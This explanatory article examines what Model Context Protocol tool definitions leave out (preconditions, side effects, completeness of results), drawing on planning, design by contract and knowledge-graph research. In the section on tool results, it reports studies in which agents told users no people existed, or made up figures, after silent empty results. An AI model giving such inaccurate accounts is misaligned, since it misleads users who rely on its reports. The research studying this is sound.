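# What tool descriptions for AI agents leave out, and whether an agent can judge a tool before calling it

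## What does an agent see of a tool before it calls it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task by choosing its own actions. The model can only produce text, so to look up a record, send a message or change a file, it relies on tools, which are functions in other software that run at its request. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, explains that the model outputs a call with parameters, and the surrounding system, which holds the code and the credentials, executes it. The model therefore has to choose a tool and fill in its parameters from whatever somebody wrote about the tool beforehand.

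The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives that writing a common format. MCP is an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Programs called servers publish tools, and programs called clients list and call those tools for a model. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found 124,267 distinct servers across 17 online marketplaces and extracted about 1.33 million tool specifications from their code. Eighteen of those tools, from different servers, all send email through Gmail, under names such as `send_gmail_message`, `gmail_send` and `send_via_gmail`. An agent offered several of them has little to choose by except their tool definitions. A tool definition is everything published about a tool before a call: its name, description text, schemas and annotations.

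### From listing to result

MCP revisions are named by date. The current one is 2026-07-28, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next. The specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a cycle that can be summarized in five steps.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with the definitions of its tools. The server may leave out tools that the caller's credentials do not permit. The reply also carries an expiry time, so the client can keep a copy instead of asking again.
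2. The client puts the definitions into the model's context, which is the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. The user's request is in there too.
3. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and those arguments, and the server runs its code. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call at this point, though it does not insist.
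5. The server returns the result, the client adds it to the context, and the model carries on, either with an answer for the user or with another call.

A server can respond to a call by asking for more input, such as a missing parameter or the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached. In announcing the July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, who welcomed this as a way to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before the tool acts. A server can also return an error that the model can use. In the specification's sample error, a server rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and the model can read the message and try a later one. These are decent ways for a model to learn about a condition it has not met or a change it is about to cause, but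 they are available only after the model has chosen the tool and the client has sent the call.

### The fields of a tool definition

The tool format limits what information the model has at step 3. GenMCP, a software library with types generated from the official schema, lists eight fields for a tool in the current revision, two of which are required.

| Field | Status | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | required | An identifier, such as `get_weather`, which should be unique within its server |
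| `inputSchema` | required | A machine-readable statement of which arguments the tool accepts and of what types |
| `description` | optional | Free prose about what the tool does |
| `title` | optional | A readable name for display to people |
| `icons` | optional | Pictures for a user interface |
| `outputSchema` | optional | The structure of the result, if the tool returns structured data |
| `annotations` | optional | Hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data |
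| `_meta` | optional | A container for additional metadata |

The official Model Context Protocol documentation marks a tool's description as optional, even though it is the one field in which a publisher can explain what the tool is for. The previous revision, from November 2025, also required only the name and the input schema, according to the schema reproduced in Docs.rs' *Struct Tool*, a documentation page for a software library.

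Both schema fields use JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the structure of data. An input schema can require that an argument be a number, that it come from a fixed list, or that it be present whenever some other argument is. It can also include a prose description of each argument. The output schema can set the same kinds of rules for the structure of the reply. The one in the specification's weather example specifies a temperature, a text on conditions and a humidity figure, and its field descriptions add that the temperature is in Celsius. A client can use the schema to check automatically that a number came back, but not whether the number is this morning's reading or last week's.

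Of the remaining fields, titles and icons are for display to people. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The `_meta` container is open-ended, so a publisher could put a tool's preconditions there, but a client would have to know in advance which key to look for and what its contents meant.

There is no other field for what must be true before a call, everything the call will change, or how far to trust an empty answer. The Model Context Protocol specification's guidance on such matters relies on the description text. For example, a server that lets an agent create a shopping basket has to delete old baskets at some point. The specification sensibly recommends, but does not require, that the developer state the rule in the description, such as "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity", so that the model can take it into account before creating a basket.

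### An invented pharmacy catalogue

The following catalogue is invented. It has two tools, and both definitions would be valid under the current revision.

```json
[
  {
    "name": "find_interactions",
    "description": "Find interactions between two drugs.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "drug_a": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the first drug" },
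        "drug_b": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the second drug" }
      },
      "required": ["drug_a", "drug_b"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "submit_prescription",
    "description": "Submit a prescription for a patient.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "patient_id": { "type": "string" },
        "drug": { "type": "string" },
        "dose": { "type": "string", "description": "For example, 20 mg" }
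      },
      "required": ["patient_id", "drug", "dose"]
    }
  }
]
```

These are short, but no shorter than the examples in the specification, where the weather tool has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a database tool has "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner". (SQL is a language for database commands, and a command in it can read a table or empty it.) A model could call either pharmacy tool correctly, in the sense that the server would accept the arguments. A careful person who had never used them would want to know a good deal more. About `find_interactions`:

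- Does it take brand names, generic names or both? If it does not recognise a name, does it return an error, or the same empty list as for a harmless pair?
- Which database does it search, how recent is that database, and does it cover herbal remedies and drugs sold without prescription?
- Does "interactions" mean every recorded interaction or only the severe ones?
- Does the server keep a record of who asked about which drugs?

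And about `submit_prescription`:

- Must a licensed prescriber have approved the prescription first, and under whose name does it go out?
- Does the server check for allergies and interactions, or does it assume the caller has done so?
- Is "20 mg" a single dose or a daily total? For how many days? (The schema has no argument for that.)
- Does the call save a draft or send an order to a pharmacy, and does it cancel an earlier prescription for the same drug?
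- If the connection drops and the agent tries again, does the patient end up with two prescriptions?
- Can anyone withdraw it afterwards?

A *precondition* of a call is something that must already be true for the call to work or be appropriate. If `patient_id` matches no registered patient, the call fails and the agent gets an error message. If nobody has checked the patient's allergies, the call is inappropriate but may well succeed, and the agent gets no signal that anything was wrong.

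An *effect* is any change a call makes, and a *side effect* is an effect beyond the tool's stated purpose. If `submit_prescription` adds an entry to the patient's record and also bills the patient's insurer, the bill is a side effect. Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on how the publisher stated the purpose, and a one-line description can leave this unclear. For example, "submit" may or may not include sending the order to a pharmacy. Even `find_interactions`, which looks as if it changes nothing, has a side effect if it logs the query under the user's name.

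An *epistemic assumption* is an assumption about coverage, completeness or meaning that a conclusion from a tool's result depends on. Suppose `find_interactions` returns an empty list for the blood thinner warfarin and a herbal remedy. An agent that concludes they are safe to combine has assumed that the tool recognised both names, that the database covers herbal remedies, and that its records for the pair are complete. The call succeeded, so any mistake is in how the agent interprets the result.

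*Grounding* means that the source consulted defines the terms a task uses, rather than just containing matching labels. The notion comes from work on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026), in *Discoverable Agent Knowledge*, compare two such graphs that both use the label "Invited_speaker". The first graph's schema defines an invited speaker as someone who contributes an invited talk. The second graph attaches the label to some people, but its schema doesn't define it. A query returns names from either graph, but an agent can tell what the names have in common only in the first. The pharmacy catalogue likewise uses the words "interactions" and "dose" without defining them.

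*Fitness* is whether a tool suits a particular agent's task, as distinct from its general quality. Even if `find_interactions` is accurate, fast and well maintained, it might suit a student who wants examples of known interactions for an essay but not an agent deciding whether a prescription can go ahead, because that agent needs to know what an empty list means. Payne and colleagues also treat fitness as relative. In their example, a knowledge graph can be highly useful to a medical agent that shares its clinical vocabulary and worthless to a legal agent that does not. A publisher therefore cannot settle a tool's fitness for every agent with a rating, and can only supply the facts each agent needs to work it out.

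### The definition and the code

A person with those questions could answer many of them by reading the server's program, but the model cannot do this in the ordinary cycle. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as a pair (*D*, *C*), where *D* is the name, input schema and description text, and *C* is the code that will run. The model plans with *D* alone, and MCP has no built-in mechanism to verify that *D* describes *C* accurately or completely. In the paper's example, a tool is described as a weather query. Its code fetches the weather, but also saves the city to a local usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had harmless reasons, such as improving later recommendations, but neither the model nor the user could have learned of these extra actions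 from the definition.

The human who can refuse the call at step 4 is hardly better able to judge it. If `submit_prescription` cancels the patient's earlier prescription, the human can't learn that from a confirmation box showing only the tool's name and three arguments.

The protocol is not designed to show an agent a tool's code, but the agent can sometimes find it elsewhere. Tang and colleagues extracted their 1.33 million specifications from publicly available source code, and an agent with web access could read the same repositories. Still, a tool definition has no standard field for the code or a link to it, and when a server runs on someone else's machine, the agent can't be sure it is running the public version.

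### The claim under examination

In May 2026, Payne and colleagues argued that current MCP tool descriptions specify neither what an agent must already know for a call to make sense nor which concepts the tool supplies, and so "an agent cannot assess a tool's fitness without invoking it". They made this claim in a research agenda at the end of a theoretical paper about knowledge graphs and offered no experiment to support it.

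The claim that an agent cannot judge a tool from its definition is too strong if taken literally. In their formal definition for knowledge graphs, Payne and colleagues count published metadata as enough to assess a source's fitness if it establishes either that the source suits the task or that it does not. By that standard, the definition of `submit_prescription` is enough for an agent that wants to book a train, because it shows that the tool is unsuitable. Definitions rule out the great majority of tools for any given task, and agents could hardly function otherwise.

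The claim is much harder to dismiss for the remaining tools, whose names and descriptions look right. How much harder depends on what "assess" requires. One line of prose and a schema will rarely be enough for proof, but if a well-founded estimate is enough, the model's general knowledge of pharmacies, databases and email may fill in part of what the publisher left out. The agent could instead call the tool to find out what it does. That carries little risk with `find_interactions`, but calling `submit_prescription` may send a real order to a pharmacist.

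## Which preconditions and side effects can a tool schema not express?

The input schema is the part of a tool definition that software can check a call against, so it matters how much a careful publisher could express in it. The August draft of JSON Schema (2026), the standard behind input schemas, defines schemas as documents that "describe and constrain JSON values". For a tool, the JSON value is the set of arguments in one call.

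### Rules about the arguments

Besides fixing types, listing allowed values and making one argument depend on another, a schema can demand a certain pattern of characters and forbid any argument the publisher did not name. Before the July 2026 revision, MCP did not allow the full JSON Schema vocabulary, and as Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, explains, complex conditional rules often stayed in the description text or the server's code. They can now go in the schema. Here is a stricter one for the invented `submit_prescription` tool, with two new arguments:

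```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "patient_id": { "type": "string" },
    "drug": { "type": "string" },
    "dose": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]+(\\.[0-9]+)? mg$" },
    "kind": { "enum": ["new", "repeat"] },
    "previous_id": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["patient_id", "drug", "dose", "kind"],
  "if": {
    "properties": { "kind": { "const": "repeat" } },
    "required": ["kind"]
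  },
  "then": { "required": ["previous_id"] }
}
```

If an agent asks for a repeat prescription without giving the ID of the previous one, a validator can reject the call before any prescribing code runs, and can name the missing argument. (The second `"required": ["kind"]` looks redundant. Without it, a call that omits `kind` would satisfy the `if`, because an absent argument cannot have the wrong value. The official guide, JSON Schema's *Applying Subschemas Conditionally*, recommends the repetition to avoid irrelevant errors.)

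Developers often generate schemas from their code, but the tools for this don't always support everything in the standard. dottxt's *Conditional requirements* warns that two of these tools, the libraries Pydantic and Zod, do not produce `if`/`then`/`else` rules, so developers who want them have to write them by hand.

### Conditions outside the arguments

A validator must treat two calls with identical arguments the same way, no matter who sends them or what has happened in between. A schema is a function *V*(*a*) of the arguments *a*, while a precondition is in general a function *P*(*a*, *s*), where *s* is the state of everything else, including the caller, the earlier calls and the clock. A schema can therefore reject only arguments that would be wrong in every state, such as a word given as a dose, and not arguments that are wrong only today or only for this patient.

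The largest group of such conditions concerns the state of the world. The schema above can require `previous_id` to be a string, but only the pharmacy's database shows whether that string belongs to a real, uncancelled prescription for this patient. The server could list every valid ID in the schema and keep the list updated, but clients may use an old copy until it expires, which takes five minutes in the specification's example, and publishing a list of patients' prescriptions would be a bad idea.

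Other conditions concern earlier steps. Suppose the pharmacy wants an interaction check before every order. Its server cannot enforce this by hiding `submit_prescription` until the agent calls `find_interactions`, because the specification forbids a tool list that varies as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to connect one call to the next issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. So `find_interactions` could return a `check_id`, and `submit_prescription` could require one. This works fairly well, because the required `check_id` can prompt the model to look for the tool that supplies it. But the validator treats the handle as an ordinary string and would accept an invented one, so the server has to look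 it up.

A schema also can't express whether the caller is authorized. Caldeira's example is a bank transfer tool whose schema requires an approval code for amounts over 10,000 and specifies the exact code, `CMP-DEMO-2026`, so anyone who can read the schema can supply it. Caldeira says the code is a placeholder for a demonstration and that a real bank would verify the approval on its server. Similarly, if a publisher added an argument `allergies_checked` and required it to be `true`, the model could write `true` whether or not anyone had checked.

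A schema can't enforce quotas or freshness because they depend on running totals and the current time. It can cap the quantity in one order but not the total for the month. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit the rate of calls, yet a tool definition has no field for the limit or for how many calls remain. A schema can require that an argument be a date, but JSON Schema has no keyword for "later than today", so an agent may learn that rule only from an error. A schema also can't distinguish a week-old allergy check from a ten-year-old one. For that, the agent has to pass in the date of the check and the server has to compare it with the current date.

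### Tools as actions in a plan

Researchers in AI planning dealt with preconditions and effects long before language models existed. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a program that planned a robot's movements at the Stanford Research Institute. The program kept a *world model*, a set of logical statements about where things were. It described each possible action by a precondition, a *delete list* of statements that may stop being true, and an *add list* of statements that become true. For pushing an object from one place to another, the precondition is that the robot and the object are both at the first place. The delete list contains those two facts, and the add list contains the facts that both are at the second place.

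`submit_prescription` fits the same form. Let *p* be the patient, *d* the drug and *q* the dose. (The preconditions and effects are invented, like the tool.)

```
submit_prescription(p, d, q)

Precondition:   REGISTERED(p)
                APPROVED(p, d, q)
                CHECKED(p, d)

Delete list:    APPROVED(p, d, q)
                ACTIVE(p, d, $)

Add list:       ACTIVE(p, d, q)
                SENT(p, d, q)
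                BILLED(p, d, q)
```

The dollar sign stands for any dose, so the order cancels whatever prescription the patient already has for that drug. Each approval covers only one order, which is why it is on the delete list.

Suppose patient P17 is registered and takes 3 mg of warfarin, and somebody has checked for interactions. In a note, a doctor suggests raising the dose to 5 mg at the next visit, but nobody has approved the increase yet. An agent reads the note and calls the tool with patient P17, warfarin, "5 mg" and the kind "new".

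1. The validator finds all four required arguments, a well-formed dose and an allowed kind. It accepts the call.
2. A planner in the style of STRIPS tries to prove the precondition from its world model. It finds `REGISTERED(P17)` and `CHECKED(P17, warfarin)`, but not `APPROVED(P17, warfarin, 5 mg)`. It would therefore make the approval a subgoal and look for an action that adds it, such as asking the doctor to sign.
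3. An agent with only the schema goes ahead. If the server does not check for approval either, the 3 mg prescription disappears, the pharmacy receives an order for 5 mg, and the insurer gets the bill.

Planning researchers later agreed on a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) defined in *PDDL* for a planning competition. An action in PDDL has `:parameters`, a `:precondition` and an `:effect`, with deletions written as "not". Only the parameters have a counterpart in an MCP input schema. Designers of web service standards borrowed preconditions and effects in the 2000s. Babu and Iyer (2026) apply them to agents' tools in *Contract2Tool*, where a tool's contract consists of its preconditions, effects, risk and cost.

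STRIPS and PDDL both assume that an action changes only what its description lists, which makes an incomplete list of effects dangerous. An earlier system had needed explicit statements of everything an action left alone, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. In *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the paper, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed listing only the changes and assuming that everything else remains true. This saves a great deal of work, but a planner will then assume that an effect somebody forgot to list does not happen.

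In an example from the PDDL manual, a briefcase at home contains a paycheck, and the goal is to get the briefcase to the office but leave the paycheck at home. The effect of the "move briefcase" action includes a conditional clause stating that whatever is inside the briefcase moves too. With that clause, a planner can work out that it should take the paycheck out first. Without it, the planner would have produced a shorter plan that looked correct but carried the paycheck to the office.

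Preconditions have a similar problem with no complete solution. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars, the oars must be unbroken, they must fit the rowlocks, and the list could go on indefinitely. Planning researchers call this the qualification problem. Publishers can't reasonably be expected to list every condition a tool depends on, so the practical question is which ones a caller could plausibly get wrong.

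### Duties of the caller and the server

Design by contract is a software engineering method for deciding which conditions to publish and who is responsible for them. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, compares a call between two pieces of software to hiring a courier. The client must pay and bring a parcel under a certain weight. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with parcels that are too heavy. In software, the caller is the client, and its duty is the precondition. The supplier's duty is the *postcondition*, a statement of what will be true after the call. If either condition is broken, the bug is in the side responsible for it. Meyer also rules out hidden clauses, so a client that meets the stated conditions is entitled to the result.

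A caller does not have to test every precondition just before the call. If one routine's postcondition guarantees the next routine's precondition, calling them in order is enough. An agent could order tools this way if their publishers stated the preconditions and postconditions.

Meyer objected to *defensive programming*, in which the supplier repeats every check the caller should have made, because the extra code makes software more complex. MCP instead requires servers to validate all inputs. This seems right for agents, because the caller is a model that may misread a doctor's note, and the server's owner cannot fix the model. Meyer also recognised that checking early is not enough when several programs run at once. In his example, a client finds that a queue has room, but another client fills it before the first can add its item. Similarly, two agents could both see that P17 has no active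 order for a drug and both submit one. Only a check by the server at the moment of the call can prevent this.

But a server can only check conditions it has information about. The pharmacy can look up whether P17 is registered, though it may have no record of whether the patient takes a herbal remedy or whether anyone has asked. If a publisher leaves out a condition that the server checks, the call usually fails. The conditions that most need publishing are those only the caller can check, because when one is left out, the call goes through and nobody notices the mistake.

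In Meyer's system, a missing precondition means any call is acceptable, and PDDL treats an action without one as always executable. MCP has no such rule, so an agent that finds no preconditions in a tool definition cannot tell whether the tool has none or the publisher did not write them down.

### What an agent needs to know about effects

MCP does a little better with effects, because its optional annotations cover some of them. Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed the four behavioural hints, which are yes-or-no values, in a March blog post. The table compares them with five things that an agent, or the person supervising it, would want to know before submitting a prescription.

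| Question | Answer for `submit_prescription` | Nearest hint | What the hint leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | A new order replaces the old one | `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` | Which records change |
| Who is told? | The pharmacy and the insurer | `openWorldHint` | Who receives which data |
| What does it cost? | The price of the drug | None | The amount and who pays |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until the pharmacy dispenses the drug | None | How, and until when |
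| Is it safe to repeat? | Yes, within 24 hours | `idempotentHint` | Any time limit or exception |

An agent can't learn from `destructiveHint` whether a call can be undone. The documentation of Model Context Protocol's official Kotlin library contrasts destructive updates with "only additive" ones and doesn't mention reversal. Sending an email only adds something, yet nobody can unsend it once the recipient has read it, whereas a file lost to a destructive delete can often be restored from the recycle bin.

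The last row shows the limits of a yes-or-no value. A tool is *idempotent* if repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect. This lets an agent safely retry an order when the connection drops and it does not know whether the first one went through. But a patient may need the same drug at the same dose next month, and that order must have an effect even though its arguments are the same. The server might instead ignore duplicates for 24 hours, a rule that a yes-or-no value cannot express.

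When annotations are missing, clients are supposed to assume that the tool changes things, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to repeat and deals with the outside world. Neither tool in the pharmacy catalogue has annotations, so by default a client should be as cautious about looking up a drug interaction as about ordering a drug. These defaults don't help the client decide which of the two calls needs a human's approval.

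### Is good prose enough?

Unlike STRIPS, a language model can read preconditions and side effects written in prose. A publisher could write "Submit only doses that a licensed prescriber has approved for this patient; a new order cancels any earlier one for the same drug", and a capable model would probably act on it. Prose can also describe unusual exceptions that no fixed set of fields would anticipate. It is therefore reasonable to ask why anyone should want more than prose.

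Caldeira's demonstration uses the same model, prompt and bank transfer tool twice, with the rule about approval codes written either as prose or as a checkable `if`/`then` condition. The first call requests a transfer of 12,500 without a code. With the prose version, the server replies "transfer rejected", and the agent stops because it cannot tell whether an argument is missing or the account lacks funds. With the `if`/`then` version, the error names the missing code, so the agent copies it from the user's prompt, tries again and succeeds. The bank's ledger refuses the illegal transfer in both cases.

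Caldeira's demonstration shows that a schema gives precise errors without extra work, but it does not show that models ignore well-written descriptions. Caldeira withheld the code from the first call because a capable model often includes it unprompted, which suggests that the prose was working. The two versions also differ in their error messages, and a developer could keep the rule in prose and have the server return a more helpful error.

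The better argument for fields is that programs need the information as well as the model. A client needs a value it can test to decide whether to show a confirmation box, and so does a program that hides tools whose preconditions are not yet true, as Babu and Iyer's filter does. Either could use a second model to interpret the description, but the safeguard against the first model's misreading would then depend on the second model reading correctly. Fields also make omissions easy to find, since a program can count the blanks in a catalogue. In Meyer's system, preconditions and postconditions are part of the program. A tool extracts the documentation from them, and they can raise an error when a call violates them. If a developer changes an MCP server's code and forgets to update the description, no such error follows.

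Still, putting a precondition in a field does not make it checkable. If `submit_prescription` had a field containing `APPROVED(p, d, q)`, a client could see that the tool needs an approval and match it with another tool that provides one, as long as both publishers used `APPROVED` in the same way. But the client would need access to the pharmacy's record of approvals to find out whether this dose has been approved for this patient. STRIPS could check preconditions against its whole world model, whereas an agent's client usually has only the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned.

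## What may an agent conclude from a tool's result?

When `find_interactions` returns an empty list for warfarin and a herbal remedy, the agent cannot tell from that result alone whether the two do not interact or nobody has entered an interaction for them in the database.

### Closed and open worlds

An agent that reads the empty list as "no interaction exists" relies on the *closed-world assumption*, which treats any statement missing from a source as false, whereas the *open-world assumption* treats it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample source that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland and of no other country. If a user asks whether she was Australian, a program will answer "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world one. "No" is correct for Australia,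 but the same reasoning would also give "no" for France, where she was a citizen.

The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a company's own orders or a university's enrolments, since a student with no enrolment record is not enrolled. It is unreasonable for most large knowledge graphs, which people and programs assemble from web pages and which have many gaps. But an agent that never makes the assumption can't conclude from a missing record that a customer's order didn't go through.

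One compromise is to assume that if a source gives at least one value for a property, it gives them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds in practice. So if `find_interactions` returned forty interactions for warfarin, an agent might assume there were no others. But a database that covers prescription drugs thoroughly and herbal remedies not at all would meet this condition and still contain nothing about the pair in question.

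A publisher can do better with a *completeness statement*, which marks part of a source as complete. For a query σ, it states that σ(*K*) = σ(*Kⁱ*), meaning that the query would return the same answers from the source as from a perfect record of the world. The sample source names eight people whom Curie advised. If the publisher declares that list complete, an agent may conclude that she did not advise Louis de Broglie. A publisher who knows only the true total can publish that instead. If Curie received 37 awards and the source lists two, it has about 5% of them, and an agent should conclude nothing from an award's absence from the list.

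Some lists can never be complete because nobody can say what belongs on them. Albert Einstein's hobbies included playing the violin, but Razniewski and colleagues doubt that anyone could settle whether they also included going for walks. Lists of drug interactions are incomplete for a different reason, which is that interactions happen in the body and researchers have not discovered them all. A publisher could list every contraindication, in the sense of a warning on a drug's official label, because people issue those warnings. For interactions, the publisher of `find_interactions` could honestly declare, at most, that the database includes every interaction in a particular reference work as of a particular date. An empty list would then mean that the reference work has no entry for the pair, which is a much weaker claim than that the drugs are safe to combine.

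### Completeness as an effect of a call

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built completeness into the description of a tool. Their planning program, XII, ran commands on the UNIX operating system, including `ls -a`, which lists every file in a directory. Its description of that command gave an effect for all the files in the directory, and XII worked out from this that the resulting list would be complete. The authors call such knowledge *local closed-world information*. After running the command, XII could conclude that a file missing from the list was not in the directory, while treating the rest of the computer as unknown. It decided whether a statement was true in three steps:

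1. It looked for the statement among its stored facts and, if it was there, used the stored truth value.
2. If not, it checked a second store, which held the topics on which its facts were complete. If the topic was there, the statement was false.
3. Otherwise, the statement was unknown.

An MCP client has no standard field from which to fill the second store.

Completeness also lets an agent stop searching. In another example from the paper, a program is searching for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. It queries the airline, which has a complete list of its flights, and finds none. If the program can establish that the airline's answer is complete, it doesn't need to query travel agents about the same flights.

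This knowledge can expire. If XII had a complete record of the file lengths in a directory and then compressed one of the files, the record was no longer complete. Moving in a file of unknown length had the same effect. Golden and colleagues mostly assumed that nobody else was making changes in the meantime, although their working program also put expiry times on the information it stored. Publishers update drug databases, so a statement that one is complete would need a date.

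Sometimes the missing record could have been in any of several places. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests agents with questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. Even when "no" is the correct answer, by default 70% of the score depends on how the agent reached it, including whether it searched every place where such a report would be. The scoring program can check this only because someone has listed those places in advance, and an ordinary agent seldom has such a list.

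### Did the tool understand the question?

Both readings of an empty answer assume that the server ran the query the agent intended. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentProbe* that this is often false. They searched a commercial directory for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The job level `vp` returned 28,417 people, while `vice_president` returned none and no error message. When they wrote the company size range as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the server ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range.

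They then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve language models. One filter took a department, and its description offered a single example, "executive", out of eighteen accepted terms. "Engineering" and "security" were not among the eighteen and returned nothing. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. In a further test, the researchers let the agents see the results and answer the user, and 94 runs ended with an empty result:

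- In 41% of them, the agent told the user that no such people existed, though it sometimes added a caution.
- In 12%, the agent made up a figure. One answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies.
- In 12%, the agent tried another term first. None of these retries found anyone.

When the researchers added the accepted terms to the input schema, failures on the department filter fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. They are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the tools, but they released their transcripts. They also suggest that an agent do a quick check on an empty result by repeating the query without the filter. If thousands of rows come back, the filter may be at fault, though a valid filter can also match nothing.

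A result with rows in it can be just as misleading. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a calendar search returns at most five events. Its documentation mentions the limit, but when five come back, the model assumes there are no more. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 cases in which scientific tools gave incomplete or misleading results without warning, most commonly because data was missing. Their agent usually mentioned an outage but often didn't mention that a list might be cut short. They picked out likely faults before testing for them, so 91 isn't an estimate of how common such faults are.

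Agents do much better when the tool reports the problem. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tool calls that all returned something unusable. If the reply had the status "error", the model never misled the user under the main prompt. If the status was "ok", it misled the user in 8% of cases when the data was empty, 19% when it was out of date and 45% when the value had been blacked out. Requiring the model to begin by writing whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed cut misleading answers across all the faults from 14% to under 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind the current best models, so the percentages matter less than the contrast.

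*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes that the system should label each piece of evidence as resolved, an empty match, a lookup error or stale. If a required piece is not resolved, the agent must withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a person, and name what is missing. Whether an empty match counts as a "no" depends on what the source covers, which a status label can't show. Ideally, the agent would know the source's coverage before choosing it.

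### A test to run before querying

Payne and colleagues want an agent to settle such questions in advance, an aim they take from OWL-S and WSMO, two standards from the 2000s for describing web services. Their own framework is for knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph has content (the individual facts) and usually a schema, which declares the terms and states how they relate. The framework rates a graph for a particular task on four dimensions.

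*Semantic expressivity*, *E*, has two parts. The first, *L*, is the logical language of the schema, which limits what a program can infer. For a program to infer that a part of a part is also a part of the whole, the language must be able to express that rule. The second, η, is the share of the content, from 0 to 1, that uses the schema's terms as declared.

*Task-relative grounding*, *G*, is the share of the task's terms whose meaning the schema supplies. A term counts if the publisher exposes it in the schema or if the exposed terms fix its meaning. Suppose you have a complete record of who contributed which talks and which of the talks were invited. If an invited speaker is anyone who contributes an invited talk, you can write out the list of invited speakers, and anyone else with the same record would write the same list. The term is then *definable* from the others. If the schema states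 only that every invited speaker is a researcher, two people could write different lists without breaking the rule, so the term is not definable. Let *S* be the set of terms in the task, *V* the exposed terms, and *V*⁺ those terms plus everything definable from them. Then:

```
G = |{C ∈ S : C ∈ V⁺}| / |S|
```

The vertical bars mean "the number of". If a task uses six terms and *V*⁺ includes three of them, *G* is 0.5.

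*Epistemic trust scope*, *R*, describes what an agent may infer from the answers. It has three parts:

- ρc is whether anyone has checked the schema, or the schema and content together, for contradictions.
- ρe is which inferences the server applies when it answers. Suppose a graph contains the facts that warfarin is an anticoagulant and that all anticoagulants interact with a certain herb. A server that applies inference will report the interaction for warfarin. One that only looks up stored facts will return an empty list, even though the schema is the same.
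- ρs is the set of terms for which the publisher has declared the facts complete.

A graph is suitable for a task *t* only if it meets all four of these requirements:

```
L(KG) ⪰ L_min(t)     the schema language supports the inferences needed
η(KG) ≥ η_min(t)     enough of the content follows the schema
G(KG, S) = 1         every term in the task is grounded
R(KG) ⪰ R_min(t)     each part of R is good enough for the task
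```

The sign ⪰ means "provides at least what is required". A graph must meet every minimum, so it fails if one term is missing, however strong the others are. The minimums depend on the task, so an agent needs a completeness declaration only to rule something out.

*Agentic discoverability*, *D*, is about the metadata, *M*, that a publisher provides with the graph. It measures how often an agent could run the test from the metadata alone, across a set *Q* of task types:

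```
D = |{t ∈ Q : M decides whether KG is fit for t}| / |Q|
```

Suppose there are ten task types, and the metadata shows that a graph suits two and does not suit five others. *D* is 0.7, because the agent would need exploratory queries for only the remaining three. A graph that is useless for all ten scores the maximum of 1 if its metadata makes this clear. *D* therefore measures how much querying an agent can avoid, and a high score does not mean the graph is useful. *D* also gives easy rejections the same weight as hard choices between plausible sources.

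### Three graphs and a conference

In the worked example, a conference organiser wants a list of researchers who have recently published on knowledge engineering but have never been invited speakers at a major conference. The task has six terms: `Researcher`, `Paper`, `authorOf`, `Invited_speaker`, `Conference` and `givenAt`. Three graphs are available.

| | First graph | Second graph | Third graph |
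|---|---|---|---|
| Terms grounded | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| *G* | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Inference declared | None | Limited | Full |
| Invited speakers declared complete | No | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Missing terms | Cannot support "never" | Selected |

The first graph's schema declares only `Researcher`, `Paper` and `authorOf`. The graph also contains people labelled as invited speakers, but the schema does not define that label. Payne and colleagues advise the agent to look for a service that can supply the missing meanings, such as one that matches terms between schemas, and then repeat the test. Doing so would not be enough here, because the first graph also lacks a completeness declaration.

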